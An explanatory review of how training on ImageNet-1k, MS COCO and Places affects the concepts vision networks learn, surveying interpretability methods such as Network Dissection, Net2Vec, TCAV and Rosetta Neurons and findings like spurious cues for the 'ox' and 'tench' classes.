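# How training on ImageNet-1k or MS COCO shapes the concepts a vision network learns

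## ImageNet-1k, MS COCO and how learned concepts are measured

An image-recognition network is a chain of layers that turns the pixels of a photograph into an answer, such as the name of the object in it. The network learns the steps in between from a large set of labelled photographs, as an automatic procedure adjusts its internal weights until most of the answers are right. After training, some of the signals inside the network correlate with things people can name, such as wheels, stripes or dogs. In this field, a *concept* is a property of an image or part of an image that people can name. Researchers look for concepts inside networks to learn what the answers are based on. In some industries they also have a practical reason. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, notes that the functional safety standard for road vehicles counts manual inspection of algorithms as an important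 safety measure.

The photographs used for training may affect which concepts a network learns. Suppose one network is trained on close-up photographs of single cars, and another on street scenes where cars are small, half hidden and surrounded by people and other vehicles. Both learn to recognise cars, but their concepts of a car may differ. If the concepts are the same, a researcher can study whichever network is more convenient and apply the findings to the other. If they differ, a finding such as "this network recognises cars by their wheels" may not hold for the other network. The concepts might also match for cars seen close up but differ for distant ones.

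Most of the research on this question uses two public datasets: ImageNet-1k, whose pictures mostly show one main object, and MS COCO (Microsoft Common Objects in Context), which contains cluttered everyday scenes.

### What the two datasets contain

ImageNet-1k is a subset of ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how they selected 1,000 of its classes for a yearly competition. The collectors searched Flickr and image search engines for the name of each class in several languages. Paid online workers then compared each candidate picture with a definition of the class and judged whether the object was there. Each picture has exactly one label.

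ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes, and 120 of them are dog breeds. The organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds in 2012 so that the competition would test fine distinctions. A network trained on ImageNet-1k therefore has to tell apart far more kinds of dog than people name in everyday speech.

The single label also leaves out other objects in the picture. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 15% to 21% of the validation images (pictures held out to check accuracy) show objects from several of the 1,000 classes. One picture labelled "computer mouse" shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a monitor and a desk. "Car wheel" and "sports car" are separate classes, although nearly every photograph of a sports car shows its wheels. During training, the answer "sports car" counts as wrong for a picture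 labelled "car wheel", even if the picture shows the whole car.

A network can learn something different from what a class name means, because the training pictures don't always match the name. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but when Kisel and colleagues used OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify the training pictures in that class, it labelled 23.8% of them as tigers. They consider this a reliable estimate of the true share.

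In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) set out to collect photographs that are not "iconic". An iconic photograph shows a single large object, centred and seen from a typical angle. They observed that a web search for "dog" returns mostly iconic pictures. A search for "dog + car" returns many more non-iconic ones, which usually contain other kinds of object besides the two in the query. They gathered most of COCO from Flickr with paired queries like this. Workers then marked which categories appeared in each picture, put a cross on every instance, and traced its outline. Each outline defines a *mask*, a map of which pixels belong to the object, and a rectangle drawn tightly around the object is a *bounding box*.

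A four-year-old would recognise COCO's categories, such as "dog", "chair" and "car". The original list had 91 categories, but the 2014 release has masks for only 80, which are now the standard set. The 11 missing categories include window, door and street sign. Lin and colleagues also left out parts of objects, though they expected labels for faces, hands and wheels to be useful. COCO therefore has no label for car wheels, although ImageNet-1k does. COCO marks every car in a street, while ImageNet-1k labels one object per picture.

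*An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection* (Singh and Davis, 2017) compares object sizes in ImageNet and COCO. The median object covers about 31% of the image's area in ImageNet and about 1% in COCO. These percentages are the squares of the paper's scale figures, which compare lengths.

| | ImageNet-1k | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,281,167 for training, 50,000 for validation, 100,000 for testing (Russakovsky and colleagues) | 328,000 in all; 82,783 for training in the 2014 release (Lin and colleagues) |
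| Classes | 1,000, with 732 to 1,300 training images each | 80 with masks |
| Labels on a training image | one class name | a box and a mask for each object, with dense crowds marked as one region |
| Objects per image | 1.61 of the labelled class | 7.7, from 3.5 categories |
| Median object scale (Singh and Davis) | 0.554 | 0.106 |

The COCO paper describes the whole collection, which has 2.5 million labelled objects. But for the released data, *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists 1.5 million objects and 330,000 images, of which more than 200,000 have labels.

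Lin and colleagues also report that only 10% of COCO images contain a single category, against more than 60% in ImageNet. This often-repeated comparison uses a separate ImageNet set for object detection rather than ImageNet-1k, because ImageNet-1k training pictures have only one object labelled. Russakovsky and colleagues built the validation part of the detection set from pictures in which the target fills no more than half the frame, and added scene photographs from Flickr. ImageNet-1k pictures are therefore probably less crowded than the comparison suggests.

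### Classifiers, detectors and the weights they share

A *classifier* gives one label to a whole image. Trained on ImageNet-1k, it produces a score for each of the 1,000 classes, and training raises the score of the labelled class and lowers the others. The score does not depend on where the object is in the frame.

A *detector* finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each one and names it. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2019) reduces the task to the question "What objects are where?" A two-stage detector first proposes regions that might contain an object and then names the contents, while a one-stage detector predicts boxes and names in a single pass. Both kinds have to find every chair in a room, including the ones at the back, and place each box accurately.

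Object detectors are seldom trained from scratch. R-CNN, the 2014 system that brought deep networks into object detection, cut about 2,000 candidate regions out of each image, resized them, and passed each through a network already trained on ImageNet. Simple classifiers then identified the objects from the resulting features. According to Zou and colleagues, R-CNN raised mean average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, from 33.7% to 58.5% on a standard benchmark.

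*Pre-training* is the first training of a network, whose weights engineers then reuse. *Fine-tuning* is training that network further on another dataset or task. A detector's *backbone* is the part that turns the image into features, and engineers often take it from a trained classifier.

A COCO detector with an ImageNet backbone has therefore learned from both datasets. When it is compared with an ImageNet classifier, the detector has often been initialized from that same classifier and then trained on different images, with different labels and for a different task. The input size has usually changed too. Singh and Davis give 224 by 224 pixels as typical for pre-training and 800 by 1,200 for state-of-the-art detectors of the time. Any of these changes could explain a difference between the two networks' concepts.

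Enlarging the COCO images offsets part of the difference in object size. By the figures above, the median COCO object is about 100 pixels across after enlargement, and the median ImageNet object is about 124 pixels across in a classifier's input. The spread in COCO's object sizes remains, with the largest tenth of objects almost 20 times the scale of the smallest tenth.

Singh and Davis showed that this mismatch reduces accuracy. They shrank ImageNet images, enlarged them to 224 by 224 pixels, and tested a classifier trained on sharp images. The classifier was less accurate on images that had been shrunk more. They then trained a COCO detector on enlarged and reduced copies of each image, but let it learn only from objects whose resized dimensions were close to those seen in pre-training. On small objects it reached a mean average precision of 21.4, against 19.9 for the best of the usual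 training schemes. So the object sizes in the first dataset still affected accuracy after fine-tuning on the second, but Singh and Davis did not study the concepts the networks learned.

### The two datasets beside today's larger collections

ImageNet-1k is no longer a hard test or a large training set. In 2017, the last year of its classification contest, the winner's top-5 error (the share of images whose correct label is not among five guesses) was 2.25%, compared with about 5% for a trained person, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). General-purpose vision models now learn from far larger sets of unlabeled images. *DINOv3* (2025) describes one pre-trained on 1.689 billion images, roughly 1,300 times as many as in the ImageNet-1k training set. *UltraBench 2* (2026) reports that these images come from public Instagram posts.

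Both older datasets remain in use. The DINOv3 team tests its features on ImageNet-1k, and Kisel and colleagues say the dataset is still widely used, mainly for evaluation. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of methods for explaining detectors, still ranks COCO among the most comprehensive and reputable datasets for them. ImageNet also indirectly influences newer datasets. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) explains that the team behind the 142-million-image set for DINOv3's predecessor started from curated pictures, including some from the full ImageNet, and searched the web for similar ones.

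DINOv3 also compares training on curated images with training on a raw set, using shorter training runs. A simple classifier on top of the features scored 87.2% on ImageNet-1k when the network was trained on the curated images and 84.8% when it was trained on the raw ones. The gap was much wider on iNaturalist, a benchmark of plant and animal species, at 87.0% against 70.1%. The choice of data affected how useful the features were, but accuracy does not show which concepts the features contain, so researchers need ways to measure concepts directly.

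### Network Dissection: matching single units to concepts

Each layer of a convolutional network, the kind used in most of this research, consists of *units*, or channels. For each image, a unit produces an *activation map*, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the unit responds at each place. A unit whose high numbers regularly fall on wheels might be called a wheel unit. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measures how closely a unit's responses match a concept such as this.

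They needed pictures with known contents, which the field calls a *probe dataset*: labelled images for examining a network after training, as distinct from the images it learned from. Theirs, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), merges five existing datasets and adds automatic colour labels. It has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours, textures and materials to parts, objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels are masks. The procedure then runs as follows:

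1. Pass every Broden image through the trained network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Scale each activation map up to the size of the labelled masks and keep the regions above the threshold. These regions are the unit's own mask.
4. Compare the unit's mask with the mask of every concept by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two masks share divided by the area they cover together. The areas are summed over the dataset, leaving out images that have no labels of the concept's type.
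5. If the IoU exceeds 0.04, count the unit as a *concept unit* for that concept. If several concepts pass, keep the best match.
6. Count how many distinct concepts have at least one unit in the layer.

Bau and colleagues call the units that pass "detectors", a word best kept here for networks that draw boxes.

Suppose that a unit fires on 1,200 pixels, the labelled wheels cover 4,000, and the two overlap on 400. Together they cover 1,200 + 4,000 − 400 = 4,800 pixels, so the IoU is 400/4,800, or about 0.083. This is well above the threshold, so the unit counts as a concept unit for wheels, even though two thirds of the area it fires on is not wheel and it misses nine tenths of the wheel area.

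The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low partly because step 2 lets a unit fire on only 0.5% of positions, too few to cover much of a large region. Broden labels every pixel with a colour, and a colour that fills more than an eighth of all pixels can hardly reach 0.04 even if the unit fires only on that colour (0.5/12.5 = 0.04). Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many units pass but leaves the ranking of the networks stable, so the counts are more reliable for comparing networks than for describing a single one.

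They also checked the labels against human judgement, using a version of AlexNet, an early and much-studied network, trained to recognise places. In its last convolutional layer, raters found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. For those units, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. One limit of the method is its vocabulary. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, points out that a unit that responds to a sensible concept scores badly if Broden has no label for it.

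In a further experiment, Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 units of that last layer mathematically, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The later layers can undo the rotation exactly, so the network can still give the same answers, but the number of distinct concepts matched by single units fell by 80%. They took this as evidence that training lines concepts up with single units, since otherwise a random blend would have matched as many. The result also means that counting these matches can miss concepts when comparing datasets. If an ImageNet network has a wheel unit and a COCO network has none, the COCO network may still represent wheels with several units together.

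### Concept vectors: Net2Vec and TCAV

A *concept vector* covers this case. It is a list of weights that together separate a concept from everything else. The simplest version has one weight for each unit. A single wheel unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learn such weights from Broden's masks. At each position in the image they note which units exceed their top-0.5% threshold, add up the weights of those units, and squeeze the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

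M(x) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

Here Aₖ(x) is the activation map of unit k on image x, Tₖ is the unit's threshold, the square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them holds and 0 otherwise, wₖ is the learned weight, and σ is the squeezing function. Positions that score above one half form the predicted mask. Training adjusts the weights to match this mask to the labelled one as closely as possible, and the IoU on new images measures how well the layer represents the concept. In a second version, which predicts only whether the concept appears anywhere in the image, Fong and Vedaldi average each unit's activations over the whole image before weighting them.

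Combinations of units beat single units on average in both versions, and did up to four times as well for some colours. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, masks worked best with about 8 units for parts and materials, about 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Many units also contributed to several concepts. Counting concept units therefore tends to understate what a layer represents.

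Neither method shows whether the network uses the concept. A classifier might detect stripes even if they don't affect its answer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, to measure how much a concept affects the answer. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. About 30 examples were enough in some of their experiments, and no masks are needed. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's activations on the two groups. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them.

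TCAV then measures how the score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved slightly in the striped direction. This is a directional derivative, the dot product of the class score's gradient and the concept vector. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive, regardless of its size. If the zebra score would rise for 80 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8.

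Any two sets of images will yield some dividing line, so even a meaningless set produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5, the value they would expect if the concept had no bearing on the class.

Net2Vec applies its concept vector at each position, so it can show where in the image the network detects a wheel. TCAV applies its vector to the activations of the whole layer at once, so it can show whether wheels affect the network's answer but not where they are. Both methods need someone to name the concept beforehand. Schwalbe adds that the concepts of most interest are those that are not part of the network's output, such as body parts for a pedestrian detector.

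A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate model trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features in a large dictionary. It is trained without a list of concept names, so researchers then look at the images that activate each feature and decide whether it corresponds to a concept.

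## The view that the training images decide the concepts

Researchers can use concept units and concept vectors to compare networks trained on different photographs. One view is that the training images mostly decide which concepts a network learns. A network trained on thousands of dog pictures will have concepts for dogs, and one trained on thousands of bedrooms will have concepts for beds and lamps. If so, an ImageNet classifier and a COCO detector should have different concepts, because their training photographs differ so much.

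### Why useful content would get units of its own

Training favours units that help predict the labels. If one of the labels is "bedroom", a unit that responds to beds reduces errors, because beds are common in bedrooms and rare in kitchens, streets and forests. A unit that responds to walls helps less, since almost every indoor picture contains a wall. A layer also has a fixed number of units, so each unit that responds to unhelpful content leaves one fewer for helpful content. On this account, how often something appears in the images and how much it helps predict the labels should predict which concepts get units.

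Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured both in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, where the "object detectors" are single units. They studied a network with AlexNet's architecture trained on Places, a dataset of photographs each labeled with one of 205 scene types, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery". The labels don't mark the objects in a scene.

They first looked for the objects that the network's classifications depend on. They used images from SUN, a collection of scenes in which people had outlined the objects. They removed one outlined region at a time, always the one whose removal least lowered the correct scene's score, until the network misclassified the image. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom images, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. The bookcase remained in 96% of bookstore images.

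Next, Zhou and colleagues asked online workers what each unit in the last convolutional layer responds to. For each unit, the workers saw the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly, named the common theme and marked the regions that did not fit. The researchers then counted the units for each kind of object and compared the counts with the contents of the SUN images, which cover the same 205 scene categories. The correlation between an object's number of units and its frequency in the images was 0.54. To measure an object's usefulness, they counted the scene categories that it identifies better than any other object does. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units.

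Squaring these correlations shows that frequency could by itself account for about 29% of the variation in unit counts, and usefulness for about 71%. The two shares may overlap, and a correlation in a single network can't prove that usefulness causes units to form. But the result supports a more exact version of the view, in which an object gets units mainly because it helps the network predict the labels, and frequency matters less. This version also leaves much of the layer unexplained, as 115 of the 256 units matched no object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units had not finished learning, or that they represent textures and parts.

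The timing of when concepts appear during training fits the same mechanism. In the longer account of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues followed an AlexNet through its training on Places and found that units for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps. At 256 images per step, that is about 2.56 million images, or roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training images. Two units first responded to roads, and later one came to respond to cars and the other to airplanes. Cars and airplanes often appear on paved surfaces, so the road may have been a helpful cue that training later replaced with a better one.

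### The same architecture trained on ImageNet and on Places

Researchers can see what the dataset contributes by training the same architecture on two datasets. The 2014 study compared the scene network with an architecturally identical network trained on ImageNet-1k. Both started from random weights, so neither retained anything from an earlier dataset.

The workers' labels for the two networks differed in ways that match the training data. In the ImageNet network, 15 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer responded to dogs, and several more to dogs' legs and bodies. In the Places network, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Units for the same kind of object also differed from each other. Each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp, and the units for people differed in the size of the figures or in what the figures were doing.

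The ImageNet network also had more units for parts of objects and for simple elements and colours, while the Places network had more for whole objects and scenes. Zhou and colleagues found this surprising because ImageNet's labels name objects and those in Places do not.

In another test in the same study, the researchers passed about 100,000 object pictures from ImageNet and 108,000 scene pictures from SUN through both networks, and picked out the 100 images that activated each layer most. In an early layer, 55 of the top 100 were ImageNet pictures for the ImageNet network and 47 for the Places network, close to the 48 expected by chance. In the last layer before the output, the figures were 78 and 24. The choice of dataset therefore makes a difference mainly in the later layers, where most of the units for objects are.

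Network Dissection made it possible to repeat the comparison on larger networks without human raters. Bau and colleagues compared versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 trained from scratch on ImageNet and on Places, and the longer account adds DenseNet-161. In the last convolutional layer, the Places versions had units for more distinct concepts than the ImageNet versions. ResNet had units for the most concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues note that the count may favour networks with more units. The fairest comparison is therefore between two versions of the same architecture. Chance differences between training runs seem small, since three more AlexNets trained on Places from different random starting weights reached similar counts.

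Bau and colleagues suggest that Places networks have more object units because scenes are made of objects, so these extra units "may be beneficial" for recognising scenes. A network can recognise a kitchen by its stove, sink and cabinets, and a unit for cabinets also helps with offices and bathrooms. For a network that has to name a single object, the equivalent building blocks are parts such as legs, heads and wheels, which would account for the extra part units that the human raters found in the ImageNet network. Bau and colleagues also hypothesise more generally that units represent the concepts a network needs for its training task.

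The size of the lead depends on the architecture and the counting method. In *A Concept-Aware Explainability Method for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gurkan, Arica and Yarman Vural (2025) counted concepts in one ResNet18 and one VGG16 trained on each dataset, using 200 object concepts from Broden. They used Network Dissection, Net2Vec, CLIP-Dissect and a method of their own. CLIP-Dissect labels units using a model that matches images with text, and their own method averages a unit's activation over the labelled region without a threshold. The table shows how many concepts had at least one unit.

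| Method of counting | ResNet18, Places | ResNet18, ImageNet | VGG16, Places | VGG16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 29 | 28 | 25 | 24 |
| Net2Vec | 41 | 57 | 54 | 46 |
| CLIP-Dissect, cosine similarity | 111 | 102 | 105 | 92 |
| CLIP-Dissect, alternative similarity measure | 169 | 170 | 162 | 159 |
| Gurkan and colleagues, one concept per unit | 108 | 80 | 140 | 109 |

The networks trained on Places lead in eight of the ten comparisons. But with Network Dissection they lead by only one concept in each architecture, which is too small a difference to mean anything with one network of each kind. With Net2Vec, the ResNet18 trained on ImageNet is well ahead. The claim that scene photographs produce more concepts is therefore weaker than the original papers suggest, at least for these smaller networks and for objects alone.

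The evidence on which concepts appear is more consistent. Gurkan and colleagues also used their own method to list the five concepts that activated the most units in each network. Both ImageNet networks had the same list: birds, dogs, cows, sheep and horses. The lists for both Places networks included trains, bridges and airplanes, along with things such as pool tables, boats and gates. The two ImageNet networks had different architectures, but their lists matched each other more closely than either matched the list for the same architecture trained on Places, as one would expect if the dataset decides the concepts.

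But datasets also differ in their labels and in how many images each class has. Places has 205 or 365 classes, depending on the version, far fewer than ImageNet-1k. The 205-class version has about 11,700 training images per class, compared with about 1,280 in ImageNet-1k. Any of these differences could affect the concepts. For example, ImageNet-1k labels its many dog pictures by breed. If they were all labeled "dog", telling a terrier from a spaniel would no longer reduce the network's errors, and there might be fewer dog units. None of these experiments changes the labels while keeping the pictures the same, so they show the combined effect of images and labels.

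The measurement may also favour Places. Gurkan and colleagues point out that Broden's concepts come from pictures of scenery, and that only 580 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes match or relate to one of their 200 concepts. Their list has no reptiles, insects or fish, so a unit that responds to lizards adds nothing to an ImageNet network's total.

### Scene features for scenes, object features for objects

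If the dataset shapes the concepts, it should also affect which new tasks the network's features are good for. To test this without naming any concepts, researchers can train a linear classifier on the activations of a late layer and measure its accuracy on another dataset.

Zhou and colleagues did this with the last convolutional layer of their networks. Features from Places networks worked better on SUN397 and Indoor67, two scene benchmarks, while features from ImageNet networks worked better on Caltech-256, an object benchmark. *Places* (2016), which describes the scene dataset, compares features from the two kinds of network on eight benchmarks and reports the same pattern. Its highest accuracy on SUN397, 63.24%, came from a VGG network trained on the 365-category version of Places.

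This agrees with the findings on concept units, but part of it has a simpler explanation. *Deep Convolutional Features for Image Based Retrieval and Scene Categorization* (2015) also found that Places features did better on SUN397, and attributed this to the overlap between the two datasets' categories. A network that has already learned to tell bedrooms from kitchens has an advantage on a test that includes both, whatever its concepts are.

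The advantage is also limited. In the 2014 study, the Places network named the correct scene for 50.0% of the Places test images. A linear classifier using features from the ImageNet network, which had learned from object labels, reached 40.8% on the same test, about four fifths of that accuracy. Guessing among the 205 categories would give about 0.5%. A network trained on ImageNet therefore already has most of what it needs to recognise scenes. Some of this may be objects that occur in both datasets, and some may be the colours and textures of the early layers, which differ little between the two networks.

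Having more concept units does not guarantee better features either. Bau and colleagues found that networks with a larger number of distinct object units generally had higher accuracy on Action40, a benchmark of human actions such as fishing and gardening. Yet the best features for it came from the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which has fewer distinct object units than the same architecture trained on Places. They suggest that accuracy depends partly on how well the concepts suit the new task. If so, the choice between two training sets would depend more on which concepts each one produces than on how many.

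### People with fish, and palm trees with oxen

Comparing whole datasets can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the labels. Studying accidental patterns in the images comes closer. If a network uses palm trees to recognise oxen, it must have learned the connection from the photographs, because the label "ox" contains no information about palm trees.

A well-known case is the tench, a freshwater fish with its own ImageNet class. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) looked for groups of images that produce similar activations in a layer. For each image, they averaged every unit's activation over the whole picture, scaled the units to a common range, and clustered the resulting profiles. In a late layer of ResNet50 V2, trained on ImageNet, one group consisted of people holding fish. At the output, some of the groups for fish classes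 also contained only people holding fish. The researchers found that almost all the training pictures for "tench" showed a person holding up the fish.

They warn that the network may have learned the surroundings instead of the fish, but the clusters alone don't show that it did. By default, Bäuerle and colleagues drew the images for clustering from ImageNet's own training set. If nearly every tench in that set is in someone's hands, any group of tench pictures will show people holding fish, even if the network responds only to the fish. Settling the question would require showing the network a tench without a person, or a person in the same pose without a tench.

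For the class "ox", researchers did run a test of this kind. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe a method that labels the units of a network automatically. It works in three steps:

1. For each unit, collect the images that activate it most strongly, about 30 in their ImageNet experiments, and crop them to the part that matters for the activation.
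2. Pass the crops through a model of the CLIP type, which places images and texts in a shared space so that a picture of a palm tree lies near the words "palm tree". The average position of the crops represents the unit, and the nearest text becomes its label.
3. Trace the score for a class back through the network to estimate how much each unit contributed to it.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Over a hundred of its units related to dogs, which agrees with the earlier counts of dog units. For "ox", they listed concepts that should matter, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and others that should not. Units for horns and for short, rough fur contributed to the answer, but so did units for palm trees, carts and a concept they labeled "Indian person". This is because many of the training photographs show farmers working with oxen, often with palm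 trees in the background. Some also have watermarks, and a unit that responds to watermarks contributed too.

They then used an image generator to make pictures that contained these accidental features but no ox, and compared the network's "ox" scores for them with its scores for real ox pictures. They measured the separation by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random ox picture scores higher than a random picture without an ox. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. With one accidental feature, the AUC stayed above 0.98. With a person, a cart and palm trees together, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

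The accidental concepts therefore affect the answer, but mostly in combination. Real oxen still score higher in about nine of ten pairs. This is better evidence than the tench clusters, because the test removes the animal and keeps its surroundings. But generated pictures may differ from photographs in other ways that could also change the scores.

Dreyer and colleagues audited 26 further ImageNet classes in the same way to find out how common the problem is. In every class, at least some of the units that mattered for the answer responded to the background or another accidental feature. The network used snow to recognise shovels, children to recognise screwdrivers, and people with dark skin to recognise steel drums. The standard is strict, since a class fails if a single relevant unit falls outside the expected concepts, which the researchers chose themselves. Snow is also a reasonable clue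 that a long-handled tool is a shovel. Even so, the result suggests that "ox" is not a rare case.

Gaps in the network's concepts may also reflect the training photographs. The network had units for some kinds of ox, such as water buffalo, but none for the breeds Angus and Hereford. Dreyer and colleagues think such gaps show where more training pictures could help.

One of their comparisons counts against the idea that the images decide everything. They examined two ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, one more extensively than the other. The less trained network used one mop-like concept for both "mop" and "Komondor", a dog whose white, corded coat looks like a mop. The more extensively trained network had a separate concept for the dog. Both networks had seen the same pictures with the same labels. In this case the photographs supplied the resemblance, but the training procedure determined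 whether the network learned a separate concept for the dog.

### From Places to COCO

A comparison of ImageNet and Places may not apply to COCO. The networks trained on ImageNet and on Places are both classifiers, while a COCO detector does a different task and usually starts from ImageNet weights. Its concepts could therefore differ from a classifier's because of the task, or resemble them because of its starting weights, regardless of what is in its training images.

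Some findings should still carry over to COCO. In the Places network, a concept's usefulness for the labels predicted its number of units better than its frequency did, so COCO's categories are a reasonable guide to a detector's concepts. COCO has one label for all dogs, so a detector trained on it from scratch should need fewer dog units than an ImageNet classifier. The two networks should also differ more in late layers than in early ones, as the ImageNet and Places networks did.

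The Places results also suggest that a detector's list of categories may not show all the concepts it learns. The scene network formed units for lamps and buildings without training on object outlines. A detector may likewise represent wheels and windows, which COCO doesn't label, because they help to identify cars and buses.

The finding that training on Places produces more object units is less likely to transfer to COCO. COCO pictures also contain many objects, but Bau and Zhou's explanation depends on the labels as well as the crowded pictures. Objects are useful in Places because together they identify the scene. A detector has to label each object separately, and may need parts to do so, just as an ImageNet classifier does. It is also unclear whether accidental concepts would be as common in a detector. A palm tree may help it classify an animal as an ox, but doesn't show where the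 animal's edges are.

In the closest experiment on COCO itself, a ResNet18 was trained from scratch to caption the images. Zhou and colleagues examined its last convolutional layer with Network Dissection and found many object units. Since the network didn't start from ImageNet weights, COCO's images and captions were enough to produce these units. But training on COCO's boxes alone might produce different concepts, because the boxes cover only a fixed list of categories, while captions can mention anything in an image.

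## The view that networks learn the same concepts from different data

According to the view that networks converge, any large set of natural photographs leads to roughly the same concepts, because most features that are useful for one dataset are also useful for another. An ImageNet close-up of a sports car and a COCO street scene are composed very differently, but both have edges, shadows, reflections, wheels and windows, and often a human face. A unit that responds to wheels helps a classifier recognise a sports car and a detector find a bus.

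People who hold this view agree with those who think the data decide that a feature gets units because it helps predict the labels, but they expect more overlap between the features useful for different datasets. The comparison of ImageNet and Places suggested a good deal of overlap, since the early layers were similar and ImageNet features recognised scenes well. If the useful features of ImageNet-1k and COCO overlap as much, a researcher who finds concepts in an ImageNet-1k classifier could expect to find most of them in a COCO detector.

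### Two networks trained on the same images

Even networks trained on identical data may end up with different units, because training starts from random weights. To measure this effect, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015, *Convergent Learning*) trained four networks with nearly the same architecture as AlexNet on ImageNet-1k, changing only the starting weights. The four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%.

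They then passed the ImageNet validation images through the networks and used correlation to measure how similar each unit in one network was to every unit in the same layer of another. A correlation of 1 means that the activations of two units rise and fall together across all images and positions, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

Some units had a nearly perfect counterpart in the other network, but many did not. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also captures non-linear relationships, and got similar results.

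A unit can lack a match even when the other network represents the same content. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for faces where another uses five, which would leave one unit unmatched. To allow for this, they predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, and penalised the use of many units. An average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second was enough for a fairly accurate prediction. The two networks had therefore learned much of the same content in these layers but divided it among their units differently. In the three later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain why.

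Li and colleagues found that three quarters of the units in the last convolutional layer of one network had no match in a second network with the same data, labels and architecture. Finding the same proportion of unmatched units between a late layer of a COCO detector and an ImageNet classifier would therefore not be enough to show an effect of the data. A comparison across datasets needs a second network trained on each dataset, to show how much the units differ by chance. The exact figures come from a small, early architecture and may not hold for larger ones.

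### Rosetta Neurons: units with a partner in every model

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues looked for units that recur in networks with different architectures and tasks. They argue that some visual concepts are part of the natural world, so that different models learn them regardless of task and without needing labels. Their method needs no labelled concepts. It does need a *generator*, a network that produces images, and it works as follows:

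1. Generate 1,600 images, and record the activation maps of all the generator's units as it makes them.
2. Pass these images through a second network that analyses images, such as a classifier, and record the activation maps of all its units.
3. Scale the maps to the same size and compute the correlation between every pair of units, one from each network, over all images and positions. The two units can come from different layers.
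4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.
5. Repeat this with further image-analysing networks and the same generator. A generator unit that has a partner in every network, together with those partners, forms a set of *Rosetta Neurons*.
6. Group sets whose generator units also match each other, so that several units for "face" count as one concept.

People then look at the activation maps for each group and decide what it represents. The method typically found about 50 concepts for each dataset and combination of models, including parts such as noses and hands, as well as colours, shading and outlines.

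The team also tested whether the matched units correspond to the things they seem to show. They searched for generator inputs that lowered a chosen unit's activation while leaving the others mostly unchanged. This emptied a glass of beer and removed the food from a plate in the generated images.

The models differed much more in what they had learned to do than in the images they had learned from:

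| Model | Type of training | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | class labels | ImageNet |
| DINO-ResNet50, DINO-ViT | no labels | ImageNet |
| MAE | no labels | ImageNet |
| CLIP-ResNet50 | matching images with text | WebImageText |
| BigGAN, StyleGAN-XL | generating images | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN2 | generating images | LSUN cats or LSUN horses |

Four of the five image-analysing models were trained on ImageNet, and none of the models was a detector or was trained on COCO. When the generator was also trained on ImageNet, CLIP was the only model trained on other images. The results are therefore good evidence that models with different tasks or architectures can learn the same concept, but much weaker evidence that models trained on different datasets can.

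For the tench, a fish, the shared units responded to a person's head, hand and shirt as well as to the fish. Models trained on ImageNet could share these concepts simply because nearly all of its tench pictures show someone holding the fish. The generated images came from a model trained on the same pictures.

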